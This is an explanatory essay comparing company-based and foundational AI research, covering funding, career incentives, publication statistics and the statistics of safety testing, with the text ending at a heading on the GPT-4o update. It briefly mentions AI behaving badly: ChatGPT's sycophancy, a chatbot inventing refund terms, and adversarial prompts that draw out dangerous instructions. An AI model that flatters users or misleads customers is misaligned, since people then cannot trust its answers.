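# Industry-integrated and foundational AI research: how two institutional models work and what each does for safety and robustness

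## Two ways of organising AI research

Companies, universities, non-profit institutes and government agencies all pay people to do research in artificial intelligence (AI), the field concerned with machines that translate, recognise images, write programs and do other tasks that normally take human intelligence. Most of that research leans towards one of two models. In industry-integrated research, a company that builds and sells AI systems funds the work and does it in-house, and its products supply most of the problems and most of the feedback. In foundational research, people look for definitions, theorems and general explanations, usually with some protection from product deadlines. (The term has nothing to do with a "foundation model", which is a large general-purpose AI model.)

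The two models help with safety in different ways. A company with millions of users hears about failures that no theorist would have thought to look for, and it can correct them in the next version, though it also has commercial reasons to release early. A theorist can sometimes prove that a certain failure cannot happen, but often only for a system far simpler than commercial ones. Arguments about how to divide money and talent between practical and fundamental research are much older than AI, and many still start from a 1945 report.

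### Basic and applied research

Vannevar Bush, an engineer, ran American military research during the Second World War. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) advised the president on peacetime research. Basic research, he wrote, "is performed without thought of practical ends" and results in general knowledge of nature. Applied research then supplies complete answers to particular practical problems. He expected industry to neglect basic research because fixed goals and commercial pressure constrain the ordinary industrial laboratory, so he wanted the government to pay for it in universities and research institutes. His spending figures, which he admitted rested on arbitrary definitions, show the imbalance that worried him. In 1930 American industry and government together spent $140 million on research, almost all of it applied, compared with about $25 million spent in universities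 and endowed institutes. By 1940 the sums were $309 million and $35.5 million, so the ratio had risen from 5.6 to 8.7.

Policymakers drew from Bush what is now called the linear model, in which basic research comes first, applied research draws on it, and development and production follow. The political scientist Donald Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, objected that some of the best science does not fit on this line. Louis Pasteur wanted to understand disease at the most fundamental level, but also to stop anthrax in sheep and keep wine from spoiling, so he belongs at both the basic and applied ends. Stokes therefore replaced the line with a plane. One axis shows how far a search for fundamental understanding drives the work, and the other shows how far considerations of use do. Answering yes or no on each axis gives four cells, which he made famous in his 1997 book, *Pasteur's Quadrant*.

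Work that aims only at understanding belongs in the cell Stokes named after the physicist Niels Bohr. An AI example is the 1989 universal approximation theorem for neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple adjustable units. The theorem shows that a large enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, but it does not show how to find that network.

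Thomas Edison's cell holds work that aims only at practical use. *Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, 2020) describes a typical example. Google's engineers changed the program that gathers translated sentences from the web and, for 14 large language pairs, collected 29% more sentences on average with no loss of precision. Pasteur's cell holds use-inspired basic research, which seeks both fundamental understanding and practical value. The transformer is the best-known example in AI. Stokes did not name the fourth cell, which holds work with neither motive, and remarked only that it is not empty. A student who rebuilds a published model to learn the craft would belong there.

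Stokes also doubted that knowledge flows in one direction. Irving Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for working out the physics of surfaces inside General Electric's electronic components, which no scientist had seen until a factory made them. Much current research on language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) is similar, because it studies systems that did not exist until somebody trained them.

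### The transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes each word in relation to all the other words in a text, whereas earlier designs went through the text one word at a time. Eight researchers at Google published it in 2017 in the paper "Attention Is All You Need". *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?*, from the Washington policy institute Brookings, places the transformer in Pasteur's quadrant because it came out of basic research and companies built it into their models almost immediately.

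Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before*, from October 2019, describes the launch in its search engine of BERT, a transformer-based model that the company expected to improve its handling of one in ten English-language queries in the United States. In another Google post, Caswell and Liang report that by June 2020 Google Translate used a transformer to read the source sentence. The engineers kept an older design to write the translation. Their tests suggested that most of the gain in quality came from the reading half, and the older writing half ran faster. The engineers made this finding about how transformers work while trying to cut waiting time for users.

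Some of the same people were involved throughout. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018) combined the transformer with older translation methods. Six of its sixteen authors had also co-written the 2017 paper, and five of the sixteen are among those Caswell and Liang thank. People outside Google could use the published transformer design without waiting for a product. OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, built its first GPT language model on it in 2018.

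Brookings concludes that AI is unlikely to settle into a division of labour in which universities do the basic research and companies commercialise it. The transformer supports that view, but it is a favourable example, since people remember it because it worked. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), an essay on economics, also draws on *Pasteur's Quadrant* but puts the engineering approach to AI in Edison's cell. The two readings are compatible because Stokes's cells sort pieces of work by motive, and a field as large as AI, or a single company, will have work in several of them.

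### Corporate laboratories

Companies had tried other ways of organising research long before this. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, was funded for decades by the steady income of a regulated monopoly, which let it give its scientists a great deal of freedom. Its staff invented the transistor in 1947. Claude Shannon published his mathematical theory of communication while working there in 1948, a purely theoretical work on a problem that any telephone company has. The break-up of AT&T in 1984 ended the monopoly that had paid for this research.

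Xerox, the photocopier company, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. Researchers there developed the laser printer, Ethernet networking and the Alto, an early personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen. Xerox made a lot of money from the laser printer, but other companies, above all Apple and Microsoft, profited from graphical personal computers. The usual explanation is a failure of technology transfer, the handover of research results to people who could sell them.

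Google's managers tried to do without the handover. *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (Spector, Norvig and Petrov, 2012) describes teams that explore a research idea, write production or near-production code for it from the first day, and then help to run the service. The teams aim to bring users practical benefits within a few years at most. They break longer projects into measurable steps, each of which may have commercial value of its own. The paper places Google in two of Stokes's cells, use-inspired basic research and pure applied research.

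They also explain why experiment had become more important relative to analysis in computer science. Systems had grown too large for analytic methods to describe properly, they adjusted to users whose needs were hard to predict, and they learned from enormous amounts of data. Under those conditions, the quickest way to find out whether an idea worked was to try it on real users, and Google had more users than almost any other organisation.

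Google published 13 papers in 2003 and 279 in 2011. Its staff had also led more than a thousand open-source projects and helped to edit the HTML5 web standard. Spector and colleagues acknowledge that researchers so close to a product can miss developments elsewhere, and that the arrangement probably favours small improvements. They compare it to hill-climbing, always taking the next step that leads upwards, and concede that it might fail where progress needs a large leap in a new direction. The transformer, arguably such a leap, came from Google five years after their paper. They are managers describing their own system, and they do not compare it with anyone else's.

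### Four questions

Four questions distinguish the two models better than the split between basic and applied research, because companies do both kinds. An organisation can answer each question independently of the others.

1. Who pays? In the pure industry-integrated case, customers and investors do. In the pure foundational case it is a government, a university or a donor with no product to sell.
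2. Where do the problems come from? A company takes them from its products and from users' complaints. Foundational researchers take them from open questions in their field, or from a judgement about what the field lacks.
3. What counts as evidence? In a company, a better score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) or a better result with live users will usually settle an argument. In foundational work the standard is a proof, or an explanation that holds up under controlled experiment.
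4. What is the output? It may be a product, a paper, a proof or a technical standard, meaning an agreed document of requirements or test methods that a recognised body issues.

On the second question, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) shows how a research agenda can form without a product behind it. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation brought together about seventy researchers and programme managers, who identified three gaps in current AI: it copes badly with the physical world, it learns in a way that leaves it brittle, and it wastes energy and data. *NeuroAI and Beyond* objects that nearly all of industry's investment goes into one design, transformers trained on huge fixed datasets, and lays out a decade of work on alternatives. Many of the contributors are neuroscientists arguing for more neuroscience, so their diagnosis should be discounted somewhat.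 Still, no product team would have drawn up this agenda, and very little of it involves proving theorems.

The table compares five organisations on the four questions. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind is the main AI laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. LawZero is a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 to work on safer AI designs. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public body that funds ambitious research in outside laboratories.

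| Organisation | Who pays | Source of problems | Evidence | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investors and customers | Products; the company's aim of building AI that matches or exceeds people at most work | Benchmarks, internal tests, data from use | Models and products, some papers |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Google's products; scientific problems such as the shapes of proteins | Benchmarks, experiments, peer review | Models, products and papers |
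| A university theory group | Public grants, university salaries, some company gifts | Open questions in the literature | Proof | Theorems, papers, trained students |
| LawZero | Mostly philanthropic donors | Risks from AI systems that act on their own | Mathematical argument and experiment | Papers and prototypes |
| ARIA | British taxpayers | Programme directors, who each set a goal | Proofs and demonstrations, judged against that goal | Tools, prototypes and papers from funded teams |

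The two models are ideal types in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, simplified cases that help describe real ones. Only the theory group comes close to a pure case, and even it may receive company money. Some theorists work in companies. Spector and colleagues mention a Market Algorithms group at Google that analysed the algorithms and economic mechanisms the company uses to select advertisements. Universities also employ many people who build things for use. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote vLLM, a program that many companies now use to run language models.

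Officials encourage movement between the two. France Córdova, a former director of the National Science Foundation, wrote in her foreword to a reissue of Bush's report that many university researchers now work all the way from discovery to application and ignore the boundary. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes growing pressure on universities worldwide to treat innovation as part of their core mission.

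### Safety, robustness and reliability

Judging which institutional model does more for safety requires separating three properties that people often confuse. Reliability is the probability that a system works as required over a stated period or number of uses. If a translation program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on each sentence, independently of the others, it will translate a thousand-sentence document without a failure only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

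A robust system keeps behaving correctly when its inputs or surroundings change, whether by accident or through an adversary's actions. A system is safe for a given use if the risk of harm from it is acceptably low.

Google's posts contain a small example of each of the first two. Google admitted that its improved search engine answered the question "what state is south of Nebraska" with a community called "South Nebraska". The question was ordinary and the answer was wrong, so this counts against reliability. Caswell and Liang gave their translation system a meaningless string of one repeated Telugu character. The old model produced the name of an airport in Shenzhen. The new one produced "Sh sh sh", roughly how the string sounds, which is a gain in robustness.

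Neither mistake is likely to have hurt anyone, but either kind could do serious harm if the same translator were working on dosage instructions in a hospital. A system can also meet its requirements every time and still be unsafe, if whoever wrote them forgot something.

The Telugu string is also a typical piece of test evidence. It shows what happened on one input, and Caswell and Liang give no count of how often the new models avoid such nonsense. Larger samples help. If a thousand trials drawn at random from the conditions of use produce no failures, a true failure rate above about 0.3% is hard to believe, because at that rate a run with no failures would occur only about one time in twenty. Such trials reveal little about rarer failures, and even less about what an adversary could do by deliberately choosing inputs that cause failures.

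A proof covers every case in a stated set, including cases that nobody has tried. But it shows only that a mathematical description of the system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. If the description leaves out something about the real machine or its users, the machine can still fail even though the theorem is true. Many of the harms people worry about also have no specification. For example, nobody has defined mathematically what makes an answer to an arbitrary question harmless.

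### What a fair comparison would need

To test which institutional model produces safer systems, an experimenter would give matched teams the same problem, budget, data and computing power, and assign them at random to a product company or a shielded institute. The experimenter would fix the measure of success beforehand, make sure it captured rare and severe failures, and count unsuccessful projects as well as successful ones.

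No one appears to have run anything like this, and it would be hard to do. Researchers choose their employers, so the people in the two settings differ from the start. Resources also differ. Brookings reports that on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, industry's models in 2021 were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. If a company's model handles distorted pictures better than an academic one, the difference in model size may be the whole explanation.

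Random assignment would not solve every problem with the comparison. Ideas spread between the two groups, as the transformer did, and a university team that builds on a company's published design is no longer a clean example of either model. Google wanted results within a few years, while the programme Zador and colleagues propose runs for ten, so an early verdict would almost automatically favour the company. Companies also know far more than outsiders about how their own systems fail, and they decide how much of that to publish.

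The definition itself poses a further difficulty, because funding, problems, evidence and output can each vary separately. Even with only two options for each, there are sixteen combinations. A donor-funded institute that tests prototypes resembles a product company in some of these respects but not in others. If its systems turned out safer, an observer would still have to work out whether the funding, the choice of problem or the method of checking had made them safer.

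## How money, computing power and careers set the research agenda

A language model stops learning when its developer finishes training it, so it will repeat a mistake with the next customer even after earlier users have corrected it. If the developer later trains it on new material, it tends to lose some of what it could do before. It lacks what researchers call continual learning, the ability to take in new information over time while keeping the old. This ability also matters for safety, because a system that keeps learning after release may no longer behave like the version that passed its tests. Someone who wants to work on this problem needs a salary, computing time, colleagues and probably several years, and the people who can refuse these things in a company are different from those who can in a university.

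### One idea inside a company

A researcher at a company already has a salary and may only need to talk to a manager to propose a project, but computing time is harder to get. At OpenAI, as at other large technology companies, researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report from February 2026. People close to OpenAI told the reporters that researchers who did not work on language models had recently often received no credits, or too few to validate their ideas. Receiving too few credits can end a project just as a refusal can, because the researcher can't run an experiment large enough to produce convincing evidence for the next request.

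Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led OpenAI's work on "reasoning" models, wanted more computing power and staff to pursue continual learning. People close to him said the leadership turned him down, and that the argument ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Tworek left in January 2026 after seven years.

Ten current and former OpenAI employees described a wider shift of resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. In December 2025, chief executive Sam Altman had declared a "code red" over the need to improve the chatbot after a new Google model beat OpenAI's on independent benchmarks. Staff working on the video and image generators Sora and DALL-E reportedly felt neglected. Chief research officer Mark Chen rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our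 compute and investment" and includes hundreds of projects that came from the researchers themselves.

Both accounts could be accurate. Chen's category may well include long-range work on language models, where the employees say the resources went, and neither side gave figures for computing time by project. The refusal may also have had scientific rather than commercial reasons. People familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design more promising, and a grant panel might have reached the same judgement. But in a company, the same small group of executives decides on computing time, staff and whether a project continues, so a researcher they turn down has nobody else there to ask.

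Tworek made a broader complaint in a podcast interview, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He thinks all the major laboratories are refining the same transformer technology because they must keep showing strength to retain users and justify the cost of their chips. He also blames rigid divisions between teams, which make it hard to try anything that crosses them, and high pay, which he thinks makes people unwilling to risk their jobs on an idea that may fail. Tworek was a departing executive with a project of his own to defend, and he offered no measurements. Still, his description fits what Google's research managers conceded in 2012, that working close to products favours small improvements. Some researchers who share his view have left for start-ups that put research before products.

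### The same idea in a university

A professor with the same idea begins by writing a grant proposal. At the US National Science Foundation, outside specialists review it and a programme officer recommends whether to fund it. This usually takes about six months. Reviewers like to see preliminary results, so the professor has to do some of the work before anyone pays for it. A typical award lasts about three years and covers a student or two and a modest amount of computing. The professor may still have to queue for the university's machines, and the best applicant for the student post may take a company job instead. Conference reviewers then judge the papers, and when the money runs out another panel decides whether to provide more.

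| Step | Who can stop the idea in a company | Who can stop it in a university |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The researcher's manager | Outside reviewers and the agency's programme officer |
| Funding | Executives who set the research budget | The funding agency |
| Computing time | Executives who allocate credits | Whoever runs the shared machines; the limits of the grant |
| Hiring | The head of research | The admissions committee; a candidate who prefers industry |
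| Continuation | Executives, at any time | The next grant panel; the committee that decides on tenure |

Few of the people in the right-hand column can stop the idea on their own. A professor can take a rejected proposal to another agency, and a tenured professor can continue without a grant if the work is purely theoretical. These options offer much less protection when an experiment needs thousands of chips.

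### Knowledge that a firm cannot keep

The economist Richard Nelson set out the standard explanation of why companies turn down research that would be valuable to everyone else in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959). Kenneth Arrow, also an economist, extended it to the production of knowledge in general in "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962).

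Suppose a project costs 20 and would be worth 100 to society, but only 15 of that would go to the firm. The firm would lose 5, so it declines, and society misses a net gain of 80. The other 85 would have gone to customers, researchers elsewhere and rivals who, as *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (San Francisco Fed, 1998) puts it, "free-ride" on the result. A grant of more than 5 would make the project profitable for the firm. So would a patent that raised the firm's return above 20, but a patent works by letting the firm charge other people or keep them out, which reduces the total value. If the patent raised the firm's return to 25 and cut the value to society to 70, the project would go ahead, but society's net gain would be 50 instead of 80.

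Arrow traced the shortfall to three properties of research:

- Knowledge is indivisible. A finding costs the same to produce whether one person uses it or a million do, and passing it on costs very little. The price that spreads it best is therefore close to zero, which leaves nothing to pay for the work.
- Knowledge is hard to keep. Arrow imagined that elaborate tests show a metal to be resistant to heat. An inventor who hears of this and tries chemically related metals has already used the discovery without paying. Employees also take what they know to their next job. Even an honest sale is awkward, because buyers cannot judge a finding until they know it, and by then they have no need to buy it.
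- Research is risky, and full insurance would weaken the incentive to succeed. Arrow thought that large corporations could partly insure themselves by running many projects, each small relative to their revenue.

Companies still spend enormous sums on AI because they can keep a trained model on their own machines and sell access to it, which lets them capture far more of its value than they could from a theorem. They can even spend too much from society's point of view. If a project costs 20 and brings in 30, of which 25 is business taken from a rival, the firm gains 10 while society spends 20 to get 5 of new value. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a review of government support for computing research, acknowledges serious theoretical objections to public subsidies but holds that the empirical evidence still favours the general presumption of underinvestment.

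Nelson later found the argument too simple. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), he still agreed with most of what he had written, including that universities and public laboratories are generally better places for basic research because they are more likely to make findings fully public. But he no longer thought that market failure explained universities, since showing that firms do a job badly does not show how anyone else does it. He also thought that he and Arrow had treated uncertainty too neatly, because in many real cases nobody had imagined the path the research eventually took, let alone put a probability on it.

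### Which safety results pay

Neither economist was writing about AI, but their reasoning applies to safety work. When a company's customer-service chatbot invents refund terms, the company loses money or a customer, so it will pay for a fix that costs 20 and saves 30 without outside encouragement. Liability can make more safety work worth paying for. In the worked example above, a law that made the firm pay for 10 of the harm the project would prevent would raise the firm's return from 15 to 25, and the project would go ahead.

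Other results bring a company little financial return. A general theory of why neural networks fail on slightly altered inputs would help every developer about equally, so the company that funded it would gain no advantage. Evidence that a popular safety technique does not work could save other laboratories months of effort, but it would embarrass the company that found it if its own products used the technique. A public test method costs money to design and maintain, but rivals can use it for free and may score better on it.

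Some safety work might reduce revenue. Andrea Vallone, who led model policy research at OpenAI, joined its rival Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her departure told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Vallone did not comment. If attachment keeps people using a product, a company that funds research and uses it to reduce attachment loses some of that usage.

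The difficulty Arrow identified for buyers makes the problem worse. Customers cannot easily see the accidents a system prevents, so they may pay too little for it. Yet companies publish general safety research. It helps them recruit scientists and reassure regulators, and each company has reason to fear that an accident elsewhere will bring restrictions on the whole industry. A company with a large share of the market also keeps a large share of any benefit to that market. The theory therefore predicts that companies will do less of this work than society needs, but not that they will do none, and it does not estimate how much less.

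### Models, papers and citations

In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented how AI research had shifted towards companies. According to Eastwood's summary of their findings, *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, about 70% of people with a PhD in AI took jobs in industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier, and companies produced 96% of the largest models. Thompson said that academics were being priced out. In 2021, US government agencies other than the Department of Defense allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research, as much as Google alone spent on DeepMind in 2019.

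Companies now make almost all prominent AI models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 (91.6%), companies and universities together made five, and universities alone made one. Epoch AI, a research group, picks the models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or heavy citation. State-of-the-art results often need very large budgets, so the list is better evidence of who can afford to build such models than of who has the ideas.

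Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 to academia and 11.5% to industry, excluding papers with unknown affiliations. Industry's count among each year's 100 most-cited papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, but the real drop is probably smaller. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so the count of six must exclude papers that company staff wrote with outsiders, and the ranking will change as citations accumulate.

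Preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, give a more recent count. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected 12,520 papers for 2021 and 44,832 for 2025 from the AI section of the arXiv preprint server. They used a language model to sort the papers by the authors' institutions. For 2025, it labelled 18,335 papers academic, 2,594 industrial and 7,441 mixed, but could not classify the remaining 16,462, more than a third. Maganur and Kejriwal checked fifty of these by hand and found that 62% were academic and 30% mixed, so the universities' lead is probably real. The academic share of labelled papers changed little, from 62% in 2021 to 65% in 2025, while the total number of papers more than tripled.

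Maganur and Kejriwal also tested whether academics and company researchers write together as often as they would if teams formed at random. If 80% of authors were academics and 20% worked in industry, a random team of four would include both kinds with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴, or about 59%. Their index divides the actual share of mixed papers by the share expected under random mixing, and it stays well below one in every major subfield. Random mixing is an unrealistic standard, since most people write with nearby colleagues, but the result suggests that the divide persists.

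Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked at who funds papers instead of who employs their authors. They identified funders from the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences, so they missed undeclared support. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. For papers from 2018 to 2022, the median citation count was 86 with company funding, 44 with public or non-profit funding and 10 with no declared funding.

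Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% in the other groups. Those percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The company-funded group's h-index of 570 means that 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. A paper in a larger group usually needs more citations to count, so the ratio makes small groups look better. The medians are better evidence, but they do not show that company money improves research, because companies can choose to fund people whose work already attracts attention.

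### Pay and careers

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to confidential US Census employment data to follow 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. This let them track researchers who stopped publishing, as many do when they join a company. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

The annual pay gap between top researchers in industry and academia grew from about $0.3 million in 2001 to $1.5 million in 2021, measured in 2015 dollars, even without counting unexercised share options. At the 99th percentile, industry pay rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while academic pay rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Average academic pay fell by 22% in real terms, though probably in part because the sample came to include more PhD students and part-time teachers.

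The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. After 2017, the year of the transformer paper, researchers under 40 moved more often to large, long-established firms (3.8% a year, up from 2.6%), while their moves to other firms stayed flat. Academics can also work in industry without leaving their university posts, and Akcigit and colleagues found more academics with second jobs after 2017. In Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), professors disagreed about whether joint posts at universities and company laboratories had since become rarer.

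Akcigit and colleagues estimated how moving to industry changes a researcher's output by comparing people who left universities for industry with people of the same age and field who moved between universities. This is fairer than a comparison with people who stayed put, because both groups were willing to change jobs and had followed similar paths beforehand. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison group, obtaining 530% more patents and earning 63% more. The increase in patents is smaller than it sounds, because the probability of patenting at all rose by only six percentage points.

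The comparison cannot rule out that some of these people changed jobs because they already wanted to do different work. The moves also took place between 2004 and 2018, before ChatGPT, and Akcigit and colleagues did not examine whether the missing papers would have dealt with safety. Their results do show findings moving from open publication towards private ownership. Nelson warned in a 2006 essay that this can slow a field down when other research depends on the patented finding, because the owner can shut out competing researchers. His examples come from biomedicine, where companies had patented genes and antibodies.

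### What distorts academic research

Academics have no product deadlines, but their need for publications, grants and jobs for their students still limits their freedom to study what matters most, and fashion affects all three. In Maganur and Kejriwal's data, the number of purely academic preprints rose by 54% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and by another 54% in 2024. Language processing overtook computer vision over the same period. Much of the growth must reflect real opportunities, but students choosing a topic also know what reviewers and employers want. Ahmed worried that if industry's benchmarks win, academics will follow industry's lead "instead of thinking about things differently".

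Company money does not seem to be the main cause of this. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the average cited paper was 4.79 years old in company-funded work, 4.92 in work with other funding and 5.03 in unfunded work, a range of about three months. Company-funded papers cited one another more than other papers cited them, but both of the other groups had an even stronger tendency to cite papers from their own group.

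Academic fashion has been badly wrong before. In the early 2000s, many machine-learning researchers preferred methods such as support vector machines, whose training has a single best solution that theorists can analyse, and neural networks were out of favour. Despite this consensus, CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, funded a small neural-network programme that Geoffrey Hinton led from 2004. The programme helped keep alive the technology behind almost all current AI.

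Support vector machines were popular partly because people could prove things about them, and academics still lean towards problems they can solve. One common test of continual learning uses pictures of handwritten digits. The experimenter shuffles the pixels in a fixed random order, trains a network on the result, repeats this with new shuffles, and then measures how well the network still performs on the earlier ones. A student can run the test on a single graphics chip and get clear results. But reading scrambled digits has no practical use, and a method that does well on the test may be useless for a language model that has to absorb last month's changes in tax law. Company researchers have used the test too, but they can expect to find out fairly soon whether a method helps a product, while an academic can publish on scrambled digits for years without finding out. Theory also normally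 begins with simple cases, so it is hard to tell early on whether a line of work will lead to something useful.

Grant cycles delay changes in research direction. The proposal for a three-year award that began in January 2023 would have been written in 2022, probably before ChatGPT came out. By 2025, the award's final year, researchers were posting twice as many AI preprints as in 2023. A professor with such an award might well want to change direction, but the panel reviewing the next application may compare the results with what the original proposal promised. Panels that ask for preliminary results also favour small extensions of existing work over untried ideas, much as Tworek says company executives do.

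Arrow also argued that when a government agrees to cover a contractor's costs, whatever they turn out to be, it takes on a risk the contractor could not bear but weakens the contractor's incentive to be efficient. A research grant has the same weakness, since it is paid whether or not the idea works. Concern for reputation and the hope of renewal partly offset this.

Lack of access is probably the worst handicap for outside researchers who study the safety of current systems. Chandar and Frazier (2026) point out in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that researchers at OpenAI use models months ahead of anything the public has. An academic who studies the best public model may be describing faults that the company has already fixed, and cannot see new faults in the unreleased models. Developers also did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI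 lists for 2025. Outsiders can search a finished model for failures, but without the code, the data and a great deal of computing power, they cannot find the causes by changing one part of the training and retraining the model.

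## What deployment and iteration can show about safety

A company that trains its own models can trace the causes of their faults in ways that outside researchers cannot, and it can see what happens when millions of people use them. Many AI companies rely on this advantage for safety through iterative deployment, in which they release a system in stages, observe its failures in use and correct them in the next version.

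### The release loop

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated the model behind ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. Before release, engineers ran each new version on fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding and general conversation, and experienced staff talked to it at length to judge whether its behaviour seemed right. Separate safety tests could block a release, though they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested its most capable models for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and asked people inside and outside the company to attack these models.

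The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users while the rest kept the old one. It compared the two versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. If the new version did well, everyone received it.

After a release, staff watch complaints and internal measurements and look for the cause of any problem they see. If the fix is a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, they can make it within hours. Going back to the previous version takes about a day. Retraining takes longer, and the retrained model then has to go through the tests again, ideally with a new one for the fault that the old tests missed.

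In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI wrote that no amount of testing could predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology, so it had to learn from real use. It also argued that gradual release gives society time to adjust. In an earlier post, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company said it had worried about people using GPT-3 for disinformation, but the misuse it found in practice included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

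By 2025 OpenAI was making the same argument about more ordinary behaviour. Many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company had seen much less of this a year earlier, so someone writing tests in 2024 would have had little reason to focus on it.

### What a run without failures proves

If a system fails with the same probability p on every use, independently of other uses, the chance that it gets through n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible after n uses without a failure, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5% and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate is called the rule of three.

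A million clean trials therefore cannot rule out a rate of three failures per million uses. If people use the system a billion times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the trials cannot show it. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the company would need three billion clean trials, as many as there are uses in three days.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a manufacturer would need 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. A single death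 during those miles would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million. Injuries are much easier to test for because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough, which the same hundred cars could drive in about two months.

Aircraft software has to meet a far stricter standard. Designers of civil airliners often work to a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Demonstrating this by testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 340 years on a thousand. In "The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software" (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that no statistical method could avoid the need for this much testing. They pointed out that the problem remains even with a popular approach in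 which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, two will very rarely fail together as long as their failures are independent, but confirming that independence takes about as much testing as confirming the reliability directly. Experiments had already found that separately written programs fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. AI companies that use one model to check another face the same problem, especially if both models learned from similar data.

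Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (1993). They argued that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a thousand hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another thousand without failing. They also considered records of faults found and fixed over time, which is the kind of evidence iterative deployment produces, along with analysis of a system's structure and evidence of good engineering practice. Combining all this evidence supported somewhat stronger claims, but not nearly strong enough for the most critical software.

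The same arithmetic supports the developers' case for releasing systems to find rare faults. If a fault appears once in ten million uses, a million internal trials have about a 90% chance of missing it, while a billion uses on the first day will produce it about a hundred times. But the company can learn from those failures only if someone recognises them and the company hears about them.

### Assumptions that AI systems break

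The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers set during training, so if one copy gets a question wrong, the others probably will too. Test questions also come in groups of similar questions. If a million questions fall into groups of fifty that the model always passes or fails together, they count as only 20,000 independent trials. The upper bound then rises from three failures per million uses to 150. At a billion uses a day, that is up to 150,000 failures a day instead of 3,000.

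Conditions must also stay the same between the test and later use. But people find new uses for a chatbot, as when they began asking ChatGPT for personal advice, and the developer keeps changing the product. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in less than a year. Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials restarts with each update. Most updates change little, so in practice a good record is still some evidence of safety, but nobody can reliably measure how much.

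Finally, the rule assumes that nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure. Suppose one prompt in a trillion makes a model give dangerous instructions. Random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can publish it, and thousands of people may be using it within a day.

### The GPT-4o update

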